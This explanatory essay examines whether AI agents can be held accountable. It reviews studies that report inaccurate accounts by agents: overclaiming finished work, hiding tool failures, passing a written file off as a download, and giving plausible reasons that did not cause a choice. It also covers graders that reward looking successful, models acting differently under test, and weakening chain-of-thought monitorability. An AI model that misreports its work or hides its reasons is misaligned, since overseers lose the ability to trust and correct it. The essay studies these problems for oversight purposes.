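Smyth and colleagues warn against applying the rates of overclaiming they measured to all work by AI agents. They deliberately made the scenarios demanding, with large collections, nested folders and evidence scattered over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Twenty repetitions show how much an agent varies on one scenario, but five scenarios are too few to show much about how results would vary with other kinds of work. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If they overclaim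 more when they think they are unobserved, the true rates are higher than those measured.

The travel firm's agent had to look up three timetables, a shorter job than reading 519 documents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed customer-service tests that are a closer comparison. After each of 9,876 simulated conversations, a program compared the final state of the database with the state the task called for. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, the agent claimed a success that had not happened in its closing message, for example that an airline had refunded $686 to the customer's card.

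Such false successes occurred in only 6 per cent of all conversations, but they made up 45 to 48 per cent of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. By the same generous calculation as before, an owner who thought success and failure equally likely should put the odds of success at no more than 2.2 to 1 (1/0.45) after an airline agent claims it, which is hardly better than on OverclaimBench. The airline agents' claims were true more often than those on OverclaimBench mainly because the agents succeeded in 78 per cent of their tasks, so the owner had good reason to expect success before she read any message.

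In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently of the agent, false successes made up only 3 per cent of failures. Agents may overclaim less when someone else can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in a single field that differs from the others in further ways.

Agents are often less forthcoming when something stops them from doing the task at all. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 obstructed tasks. When the tool for reading files was broken, agents answered without reporting the fault in 62.5 per cent of the tasks on average. When the file they were supposed to download did not exist, they failed to report that in 60.7 per cent, and in 45 per cent they wrote a file and passed it off as the download. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but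 their definition requires only that the report suggest a success that the record contradicts, not that the agent intend to deceive.

### Complaints from everyday use

Researchers designed all of these tasks, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents on real projects. They used a language model to help extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reports appear in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. Typically, the agent said that a test, an upload or a new feature worked, and the developer replied that it didn't.

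That percentage is a share of complaints, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions, although several can occur in the same session. The count leaves out false reports that the developer believed, or noticed and corrected without complaining. The travel firm's owner, for example, would not have appeared in such data until the customer rang.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers made fewer objections per message, but a larger share of those objections concerned agents' inaccurate reports of their own work. When Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately, the increase in that share was not statistically significant. It may therefore partly reflect a shift towards the command line, where such complaints are more common.

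In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. Of these, 679 (10.3 per cent) described an agent claiming to have done something it had not done. In one case, an agent reported changing all fifteen files it was working on, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged. These numbers do not show how common the problem is, because people post about what annoys them. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, their answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

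The same users rated false reports of actions as serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds of failure in the survey, the more serious ones tended to be harder to notice. Some participants had stopped relying on the agent's account. One now reviews every change to the code before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

### Why agents might overclaim

Most researchers suspect that false reports come from training. If the grader that scores an agent's attempts sees only the final message, or checks the work superficially, an attempt that looks finished scores as well as one that is finished. This does little harm on easy tasks because the agent does the work anyway. As tasks become longer and more tedious, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it takes as little as before. A message admitting that the agent left forty files unread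 might even score worse than a false claim to have read them, and training would then discourage the admission.

Smyth and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. In one, graders gave high scores to false claims, and the model learned to make them. In the other, the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported. The scores therefore couldn't distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appeared only when users set harder tasks. Better graders would help in the first case, but in the second they would have no false claims to correct until the developer also made the training tasks harder.

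The best evidence for the explanation concerns a single older model. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Other research that Smyth and colleagues cite found that training on human ratings can make models better at convincing people without making them correct more often. This makes a common cause plausible, but Smyth and colleagues did not test whether it produced the overclaiming they measured. Such a test would require training otherwise identical models, some with graders that can see the execution record and some with graders that cannot, and comparing their reports.

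The conditions of use also affect whether agents report failures. Many of the obstructed tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. They also suggest that models treat a brief error message from a tool as a minor problem because they have no instructions for responding to it. The owner of the travel firm could address both issues without access to the training. For example, if her booking form has a "ferry time" field, that field should also accept "could not find out".

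### Asking for admissions and training them

The owner can also add a sentence or two telling the agent not to guess and to report every problem. In three models that Guo and colleagues tested, such instructions reduced the share of concealed failures from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

A developer can go further and train the model on impossible tasks, by removing a necessary tool or asking for something that cannot be done, and reward it for admitting that it failed. These tasks are easy to grade because any claim of success must be false. OpenAI introduced such training after the trouble with o3. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's later model GPT-5 reported the problem every time the requested file did not exist, but when the file existed and the download tool was missing, it failed to report the problem in 72.5 per cent of cases.

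OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had introduced the training, yet they misled in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, where every task is feasible. There is no GPT-5.6 without the training to compare them with, so it may still have helped, but it evidently did not teach them to admit leaving feasible work undone.

In December 2025 OpenAI presented a different approach as an early proof of concept. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) defines a confession as a second output, separate from the main answer. The model answers the user as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. Then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model receives a separate message asking how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was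 unsure about. The confession is scored only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it lowers the answer's score.

Scoring honesty separately is meant to remove the conflict between looking good and telling the truth. OpenAI argues that models learn to game the ordinary score because producing a good answer can be hard, and that they are less likely to game a score for honesty alone. Willison (2026) quotes a comparison with an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human informer, the model is also rewarded for reporting its own misconduct. The grader must still tell an honest confession from one that only looks honest, so the method still depends on checking, though the checking should be easier.

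According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing site, OpenAI found that the model misbehaved without confessing it 4.4 per cent of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This seems to be a share of all tests, so the nearest counterpart on OverclaimBench is the 54.6 per cent of all runs that were misleading. But the models and tasks were different, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of confessions. Asking for confessions after OverclaimBench runs would be more informative.

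The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the method on a small scale, with a model of about 8 billion parameters that persistently gamed its tasks. Training made the model's confessions more honest, and they stayed so when instructions pressured it to be dishonest, except when the instructions were an explicit attempt to break its safeguards. As in OpenAI's experiments, honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, so an agent that has lost track of the missing ferry lookup can't confess to it.

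### How much a strategic self-report can add

However good the training, the owner may not know whether a given agent reports honestly or says whatever suits its purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that in the second case certain self-reports add nothing to testing. The result concerns claims by an agent B about what it can tell apart. Suppose B claims to be able to distinguish a summer timetable s₁ from a winter timetable s₂. Mahran assumes that B's reply β(s) to an input s depends only on what B perceives of it, P(s):

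β(s) = E(P(s))

where E turns perceptions into replies. If B in fact perceives the two timetables as the same, then P(s₁) = P(s₂), and therefore β(s₁) = β(s₂). An evaluator who can tell the timetables apart sends B each of them and asks for it back. B must give the same reply both times, and that reply can match at most one of them. The test exposes the false claim, but the evaluator could have run it without hearing the claim.

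Now suppose B can distinguish the timetables but claims that it cannot. It can answer every question as an agent without the ability would, so no test of its behaviour will reveal the difference. The claim is again worthless to the evaluator, this time because an agent that lacks the ability would say the same thing.

The proof assumes that B keeps no memory between questions, that replies reach the evaluator unchanged, and that B can work out the replies it needs for the imitation. The evaluator must also present both timetables to B. Many real agents do keep a memory, and imperfect imitation can expose them. The proof also covers only claims about abilities. "I opened the ferry timetable" is a claim about an event, which an execution record can refute even if the agent's behaviour never does.

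The owner therefore needs evidence of the agent's conduct from a source that the agent does not control. Mahran shows that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the evaluator checks the sources against one another and the model does not affect the others. A log that the model cannot write to adds an independent source, unlike an explanation from the model in the same stream of text as its report.

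### Tying claims to evidence

A claim-to-evidence check splits an agent's report into separate claims, looks in the record for an action that supports each one, and flags any claim without one. For example, it would split "All connections checked" into three claims, one each for the flight, the train and the ferry. If the record shows that the agent visited only the flight and train timetables, the tool flags the ferry claim before the customer leaves home. Smyth and colleagues mention several such tools, and the part of OverclaimBench that counts the files an agent touched works on the same principle.

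Many firms have a second language model read the agent's transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with several kinds of prompt, and measured how often they rated a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the task. The judges relied on confident closing phrases, which also appear in false claims of success.

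A simple statistical program trained on the wording of earlier conversations scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations for human review, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best language model caught 13 per cent. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse. He recommends using it to choose which conversations people should look at first. Where more is at stake, he recommends comparing the agent's actions directly with the resulting state of the system.

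The travel firm can make that comparison with a short program, rather than a language model, that matches the carriers in a booking with the timetable pages in the record. Smyth and colleagues similarly used a program to establish which files the agent had touched, and a language model only to classify what the agent reported about them. Claims like "I weighed up the alternatives" can't be checked against the record in this way, and a check can at best show that the agent had the alternatives available to it. Records can also be falsified, so the reliability of these checks depends on how well the software that keeps the record is protected.

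## Whether AI agents can explain why they acted as they did

An execution record can show that the travel firm's agent never opened the ferry timetable, but not why. An account has to include the agent's reasons as well as its actions, and the owner can't look up the reasons.

### Causes, offered reasons and justifications

Suppose a firm requires at least an hour between a customer's plane and train, and two flights would get the customer to her train. The agent books the later one. When the owner asks why, it answers that this flight leaves 90 minutes for the change. In fact, it chose the flight because the booking site listed it first, and it would have booked the other one if the list had been reversed.

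The cause of an action is whatever made the difference to it, here the order of the list. The offered reason is the explanation the agent gives, here the 90 minutes. A justification shows that the action meets a standard the forum accepts, such as the one-hour rule. The agent's answer is wrong about the cause but still justifies the booking.

An agent can also correctly explain why it acted without justifying what it did. Suppose it didn't check the ferry timetable because the ferry had run on all its earlier bookings, and it tells the owner so. She now knows the cause, but it doesn't justify the omission because her instructions required the agent to check the timetable every time.

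Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Faithfulness is separate from whether the behaviour was justified, so an agent can defend a good decision with reasons that didn't produce it. The owner needs a justification to decide whether to let a booking stand, but she needs to know the cause if she wants to prevent the next failure.

### What the earthquake robots can do

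In an earthquake case that Cranefield and Oren invented, the operator learns by asking questions that a rule kept the late supply robot from requesting a new aerial survey because its map was less than a day old. The operator also questions the rescue robot that had blocked the direct route, which confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue.

The supply robot made no request because it was following the rule. The fault is in the rule, not the robot, so the operator changes the limit to one hour for every robot.

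For this exchange, an agent must first store its reasons, because a list of actions would show that the robot made no request but not which rule prevented it. Cranefield and Oren want an agent to record what it knew at each decision, the options it considered, its choice and justification, and the result. They concede that there may be no provably correct answer to how much of this is enough. The agent must also answer follow-up "why" and "what if" questions, such as whether it would have requested a survey under a one-hour limit. Finally, it must be able to change, so that the new limit governs its later decisions.

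Even an agent that does all this may leave out what matters most. In the same story, a mapping drone loses its charge in the cold and falls because its preflight battery check ignored temperature. The drone could have described that check perfectly without mentioning temperature, so someone else had to notice the omission.

The robots' explanations are more reliable than those of the travel firm's agent because their software follows an explicit rule, and the rule they cite is the one that determined what they did. A language model computes each word from billions of numerical weights, and nothing in its design guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined what it did.

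### What models write down before they answer

A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, is the nearest thing it has to stored reasons. Researchers test whether this text is faithful by introducing a known influence on the answer, such as a hint in the question, and checking whether the text mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

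*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7 per cent of cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with little difference by model size.

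Young also applied a looser check, which accepted any passage with telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser check |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
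| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the strict judge found that they presented his opinion as the deciding factor only about half the time. Similarly, a clerk who books an airline to please his manager and writes "the manager also likes this airline" has mentioned her without admitting that pleasing her was his reason.

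Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, because each comparison used one run with the hint and one without. The exact rates are uncertain, but both studies found that models often don't mention something that changed their answer.

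The owner of the travel firm would usually see less than Young did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, and a short reply has no room to explain how the model chose it. Either way, someone who reads only the final message misses most of what the model wrote about its reasons.

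Buyers of commercial models may not be able to read the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendor documentation, OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

The full text of a model's reasoning also does not always reveal what the model will decide. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), researchers gave one model another model's reasoning about whether to recommend honesty or deception, cut off just before the decision. The predicting model was about 97 per cent accurate when the recommendation was honest, but no better than chance (about 53 per cent) when it was deceptive, even after nearly 1,000 words of reasoning.

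### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced a large computation, but what it includes may still be accurate. The researchers took cases that a hint test had labelled unfaithful, replaced the written reasoning with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the written reasoning had contributed to the original answer, though it never named the hint.

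In another test, three small models answered the same questions many times. When given a professor's hint, one model had about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that it had often left the hint out for brevity. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made almost no difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

The objection is a sound point about faithfulness, but it is of little use to the owner. The incomplete explanations in these tests leave out the factor that changed the answer. She also has only one chain of thought for each booking, the one that came before the payment, so it doesn't help her that one of fifteen others might have mentioned the order of the list.

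An agent's written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can also solve more without writing their reasoning down, and that some forms of training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The paper predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. If an agent chooses a flight without writing down any reasoning, there is no record of its reasons to consult.

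### Asking the agent why

The operator in the earthquake case got most of the explanation by asking the agent. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone asks a language model why it answered as it did. They used requests with predictable answers, such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always includes Einstein. They then inserted a sentence giving a reason to leave Einstein out into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

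The insertions reduced the share of lists that included the expected name from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

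Otherwise the models generally gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the follow-up apparently went to every run with an insertion, including those where the name had stayed on the list. But that can't explain why the same model disclosed plausible reasons four to fourteen times as often as extreme ones, which are the reasons an overseer would most want to know.

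When asked why it did something, the earthquake robot retrieves a stored rule. A language model instead writes new text, much as it writes anything else, with a strong tendency towards what sounds acceptable. When the owner asks about the flight, she should expect an answer like the 90 minutes, whatever the cause.

### Whether models can observe their own internal states

A model might still give true answers if it had some access to its own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for such access in Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that activity to the model during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept in about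 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable settings. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and says failure is the norm.

In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that point, it replied that it had intended the word. So the model seems to consult its earlier internal state when asked whether it meant to do something, and altering that state can lead it to accept as intended an action it never chose.

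Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can notice an injection without introspecting, since it may merely register that something is unusual. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models, so it does not refute his result for those models, but the same doubt applies.

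A model can also have access to an internal state and still not report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave a model an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable at the point where the answer forms, and with training the model learned to name it without error. Without such training, none of the paper's ways of asking produced more reports than the comparison runs, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

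The most encouraging result for the owner comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Models were trained to weigh options using randomly chosen weights, as if one buyer cared mostly about price and another mostly about comfort. The models then reported their weights accurately, though nobody had told them what these were. They may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observed a decision as it happened. An owner could still use such knowledge to learn how much her agent generally cares about price, but she would learn less about how it made a particular booking.

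### Finding the cause without asking

The last requirement was the ability to change. The owner can change a language-model agent in a minute by rewriting its instructions or restricting its permissions, but knowing what to change is harder. If the agent blames a slow website for the missed ferry check, the owner might give it more time to load pages, but this will improve the checks only if slow pages were the cause.

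She can find out by experiment, as Young and Hao did. Suppose she saves the search results from 20 old bookings and has the agent choose a flight from each list twice, the second time with the order reversed. If it takes the top flight in 18 of the 20 original lists and 17 of the reversed ones, the order is driving its choices, whatever it says about allowing time to change planes. She can then have the software shuffle the results and repeat the test to see whether that worked.

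She can answer a "what if" question this way without relying on the agent's word. An employer can't do the same with a clerk, because the clerk would remember the first booking when making the second. But runs vary, so she needs a fair number of them, and the provider may have updated the model since the booking. The experiment also tests only causes she has thought of, which is the same problem the supervisor had with the cold drone.

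### People invent reasons too

Defenders of AI agents can reply that this standard is too high, since people also give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone answers a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive. The term fits language models' explanations rather well, because it doesn't imply that the models are lying.

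*Stranger than Fiction* recounts the classic evidence, a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson. In a supposed consumer survey, they asked people to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to take the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention its position when they explained their choice. The travel firm's agent acted similarly when it took the flight at the top of the list and talked about connections.

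*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation, and people could be led to explain why they had picked the face they had rejected. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed the change in nearly 41 per cent of these trials.

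Later work gives a more favourable view of people's self-knowledge. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, many participants notice a swap, and some who notice may not report it. In the study by Sagana and colleagues, once people knew that some of their ratings had been altered and tried to recall the originals, they adopted a false rating in only 3 per cent of the trials. The choices in these experiments also mattered little. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options that differ in several respects, such as homes or films. They inferred from participants' choices how the participants had made them, and compared this with what the participants reported. Accuracy varied a great deal, but participants were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists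 had predicted.

Choosing a booking is much more like choosing a home than choosing between identical stockings. A clerk who weighed price against time when changing a booking can probably give a fair account of the choice, though he may not know that he was also drawn to the top of the list. Accountability can therefore work with imperfect explanations, as it always has with people, but the flaws in people's explanations give the owner no reason to believe her agent's.

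The comparison also leaves out the ways employers can check human explanations. An employer who doubts a clerk's explanation can ask a colleague who sits nearby, and she has years of experience judging what people say. She has far less experience with AI agents. An agent's tendency to invent reasons also has a wider effect than a clerk's, because it is present in every office that uses the same model.

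### Reasons that the forum can test

Perhaps the owner doesn't need the true cause. On this view, a reason is good enough if the forum can test it and it meets the forum's standard, even if the agent came up with it only afterwards. Anyone can confirm the 90 minutes from the timetable, the firm's rule requires 60, and the customer will make her train whatever caused the agent to book that flight.

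Much of human accountability depends on whether a decision can be justified, regardless of how it was made. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city council whose storm drains can cope with the worst rain in twenty years but not the worst in a hundred. After an extreme flood, the council can defend itself by showing that building drains to this standard is national or international best practice. The drains' adequacy doesn't depend on whether the engineers had best practice in mind or just copied the previous plans.

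The history that Cranefield and Oren trace, following Day and Klein, suggests where the approach works best. Auditors in ancient Egypt and the Greek city states compared a steward's accounts with clear standards. Athenian officials had to justify themselves to an assembly, where people could disagree about the standard itself, so persuasive speech counted for more. Language models are good at persuasive speech, so their reasons are safest to rely on when the forum sets a clear standard beforehand and checks the facts itself, as an auditor would. For a connection, a clear standard would be "at least 60 minutes" rather than "convenient".

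Even with clear standards, checking an agent's reasons one booking at a time can miss extra costs that build up over many bookings. Both flights in the example satisfied the one-hour rule, so an agent that looks for a reason afterwards will find one for either. Suppose the agent always books the top flight in the list, the booking site sells that place, and the flights there cost £12 more on average than the next suitable one. Over 200 bookings the customers pay £2,400 extra, yet every booking passes the test. The extra cost shows up only when someone compares many bookings with the alternatives, or reverses the list to see whether the agent's choices change.

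Some standards also concern what caused the agent's choice. If the firm promises customers that paid placement never influences its choice of flight, facts about connection times can't show that it kept the promise. The owner has to know whether paid placement affected the choice. Changing the paid placements in the list and seeing whether the agent chooses differently gives her better evidence than anything the agent tells her.

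## Whether something that cannot be punished can be accountable

Suppose the owner of the travel firm now knows that her AI agent skipped the ferry check, and why. If a clerk had skipped it, she could reprimand him, give him other work or dismiss him. The AI agent has no pay, career or reputation to lose. Whether it can still be accountable to her depends on what accountability requires, which writers on the subject disagree about.

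### The thin view

On the thin view, an agent is accountable if it answers to a principal who can correct it or take the task away. The owner can question her agent, rewrite its instructions or cancel the subscription. Correcting or removing the agent makes the next customer safer, and it is hard to see what the agent's suffering would add.

Moral philosophy offers this view some support. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it, and that how others react to a bad answer is a separate question. She discusses a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them. Martha might silently give up hope, or she might snap at him. George has done the same thing either way, so Smith sees no reason to think he bears a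 different kind of responsibility when Martha snaps.

This separates responsibility from sanctions, but it doesn't clearly make the AI agent responsible. Smith holds that people answer only for what reflects their own judgment of reasons, so nobody has to justify their height. Perhaps the agent skipped the timetable because it judged the check unnecessary, or perhaps nothing it does counts as judgment. In the second case, it fails Smith's test whether or not it can be punished.

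Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, builds on Smith's work and concludes that people can meaningfully treat care robots as answerable, though not as accountable. For Kropf, a good answer must be sincere and appeal to moral standards that others could accept. He imagines a patient who injures another patient and explains that hurting people is fun, which is a sincere answer but ignores those standards. The travel firm's agent gave a respectable reason for its choice of flight, but the answer was insincere because that reason had not produced the choice. Kropf thinks that current robots can be sincere only in a minimal sense.

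### The institutional view

Kun insists on sanctions because a powerful actor can refuse to explain itself, or can explain itself and carry on as before. His historical example is Magna Carta, which allowed any four of 25 elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress. If he gave none, the 25 could enforce the charter by military force.

Sanctions in this sense can be mild. When auditors examined whether the hiring company pymetrics tested its models properly for discrimination, the only sanction was publication, and they agreed to give the company 30 days to correct any faults first. Britain's data-protection regulator imposed a harsher sanction when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Both sanctions targeted companies, and Kun wants the system to put pressure on the parties that develop and operate the AI.

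Kun notes that Staffan Lindberg, a political scientist, gives sanctions a narrower role, counting only those for failing to answer or answering inadequately as part of accountability. By that standard, the owner could punish the false message "all connections checked" as part of accountability, but she would have to deal with the skipped check itself separately.

A sanction is supposed to put pressure on someone, and cancelling the subscription puts little on anyone. The agent has no reason to avoid cancellation, and its provider will hardly notice the loss of one small customer. If cancellation did count as a sanction, the thin and institutional views would be the same. Kun scorns the idea that dissatisfied users can keep AI companies in check by leaving, comparing it to the king telling barons who feel plundered to move out of England. The woman on the quay cannot leave, because she never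 subscribed.

### The moral view

On the moral view, accountability requires someone who can fittingly be blamed and can care about being blamed. The idea goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which starts from feelings such as gratitude and resentment, which he called reactive attitudes. Mason (2013) explains in *Attitudes, Reactive* that these are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone steps on your toe on a crowded bus, it matters whether he stumbled or did it on purpose, even if the pain is the same.

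When someone stumbles, people excuse the action but still see him as a morally responsible agent. In other cases they stop seeing someone that way, and they manage or treat him instead of resenting him. Strawson called this the objective attitude, as The Open University explains in its course on his essay. The owner takes this attitude to her AI agent when she blocks every payment until the record shows that the agent visited the timetable.

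David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the article to which Smith was replying under the same title. According to the review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Responsibility from the Margins*, each kind evaluates something different:

- attributability evaluates a person's character;
- answerability evaluates a person's judgment;
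- accountability evaluates a person's regard for others.

A clerk who skipped the ferry check might have a careless character, might have judged that ferry timetables rarely change, or might have cared too little about the customer. For Shoemaker, the last of these, a lack of regard, makes it right to hold the clerk to account. By this he means sanctioning the clerk, and an angry reproach counts as a sanction. A person can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. An AI agent may have stable tendencies that resemble a character, and it can produce reasons for what it did. But resenting its lack of regard makes sense only if it was capable of regard.

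*Owning Decisions*, an article that applies the same distinctions to AI decision support, adds two usual preconditions of accountability: the agent must know what it is doing and have control over it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call these preconditions a red herring. Psychological research suggests that people often don't know why they acted and have less conscious control than they suppose, yet they still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant follow philosophers who justify this practice by its effect on future conduct. They compare being a responsible agent to mountain biking, a skill people keep up only with work and feedback. The feedback comes from other people's anger and disappointment, which work because the person at fault is vulnerable to them.

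Vallor and Vierkant illustrate this with a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who misses a disease may never find out why, but her patient knows whom to confront, and his distress may lead her to ask a colleague next time. An AI system might instead make the diagnosis, with a team of professionals checking only samples of its results. None of them has met the patient, and none is clearly the person who owes him an answer. If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she would owe him one, even if she understood the mistake no better than the team does. The gap therefore comes partly from how organisations divide up the work.

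Another philosopher, D. L. Gogoshin, proposes that a machine counts as a responsible agent if it reliably follows moral norms. Vallor and Vierkant reject this, citing a comparison with an asteroid, which does not become responsible just because someone can steer it away from the Earth. That is a good reason not to call the AI agent a moral agent. But the owner may not need a moral agent if she only wants something to open the ferry timetable.

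Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, considers responsibility from the perspective of the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility patient and who may demand reasons. He assumes that only humans can really give reasons, so an AI system's explanations matter because they help a human answer to other humans. The agent's owner can then use the execution record to tell a customer what went wrong. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, thinks it is worthwhile to get answers from some devices too, even if the demand may seem strange. The two positions are compatible as long as a person takes responsibility for the machine's answers.

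Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that the most basic dispute among theorists of responsibility is over the role of deserved harm. If holding someone to account means giving them the harm they deserve, an agent that cannot suffer cannot be held to account. If the aim is better conduct and repair, the question is which effects of punishment could be achieved by other means.

### What sanctions do

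*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists four functions of sanctions: deterrence, retribution, the removal of a faulty agent, and reform. The customer would add compensation.

Of the purposes of punishment, reform is the easiest to achieve with AI agents. A reprimand may not change how a clerk behaves, but a block on payments works even if the agent has learned nothing. The developer can also retrain the model, which corrects every copy at once. The travel firm can't do that, however, and the effect of training can be narrow. OpenAI trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but later models still hid gaps in feasible work. Leibo and colleagues also point out that an agent may combine one company's base model with another's fine-tuning and a third's data, so it may be unclear which part needs correcting.

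Correction alone probably doesn't amount to holding the agent to account. A mechanic who replaces worn brakes corrects a car but does not hold it to account. The agent's owner is in a different position if she learns what to change from the agent's own answers, as the supply robot's operator learned about the rule on old maps. With a language model, she will usually learn more from the record and from experiments, so her position is closer to the mechanic's.

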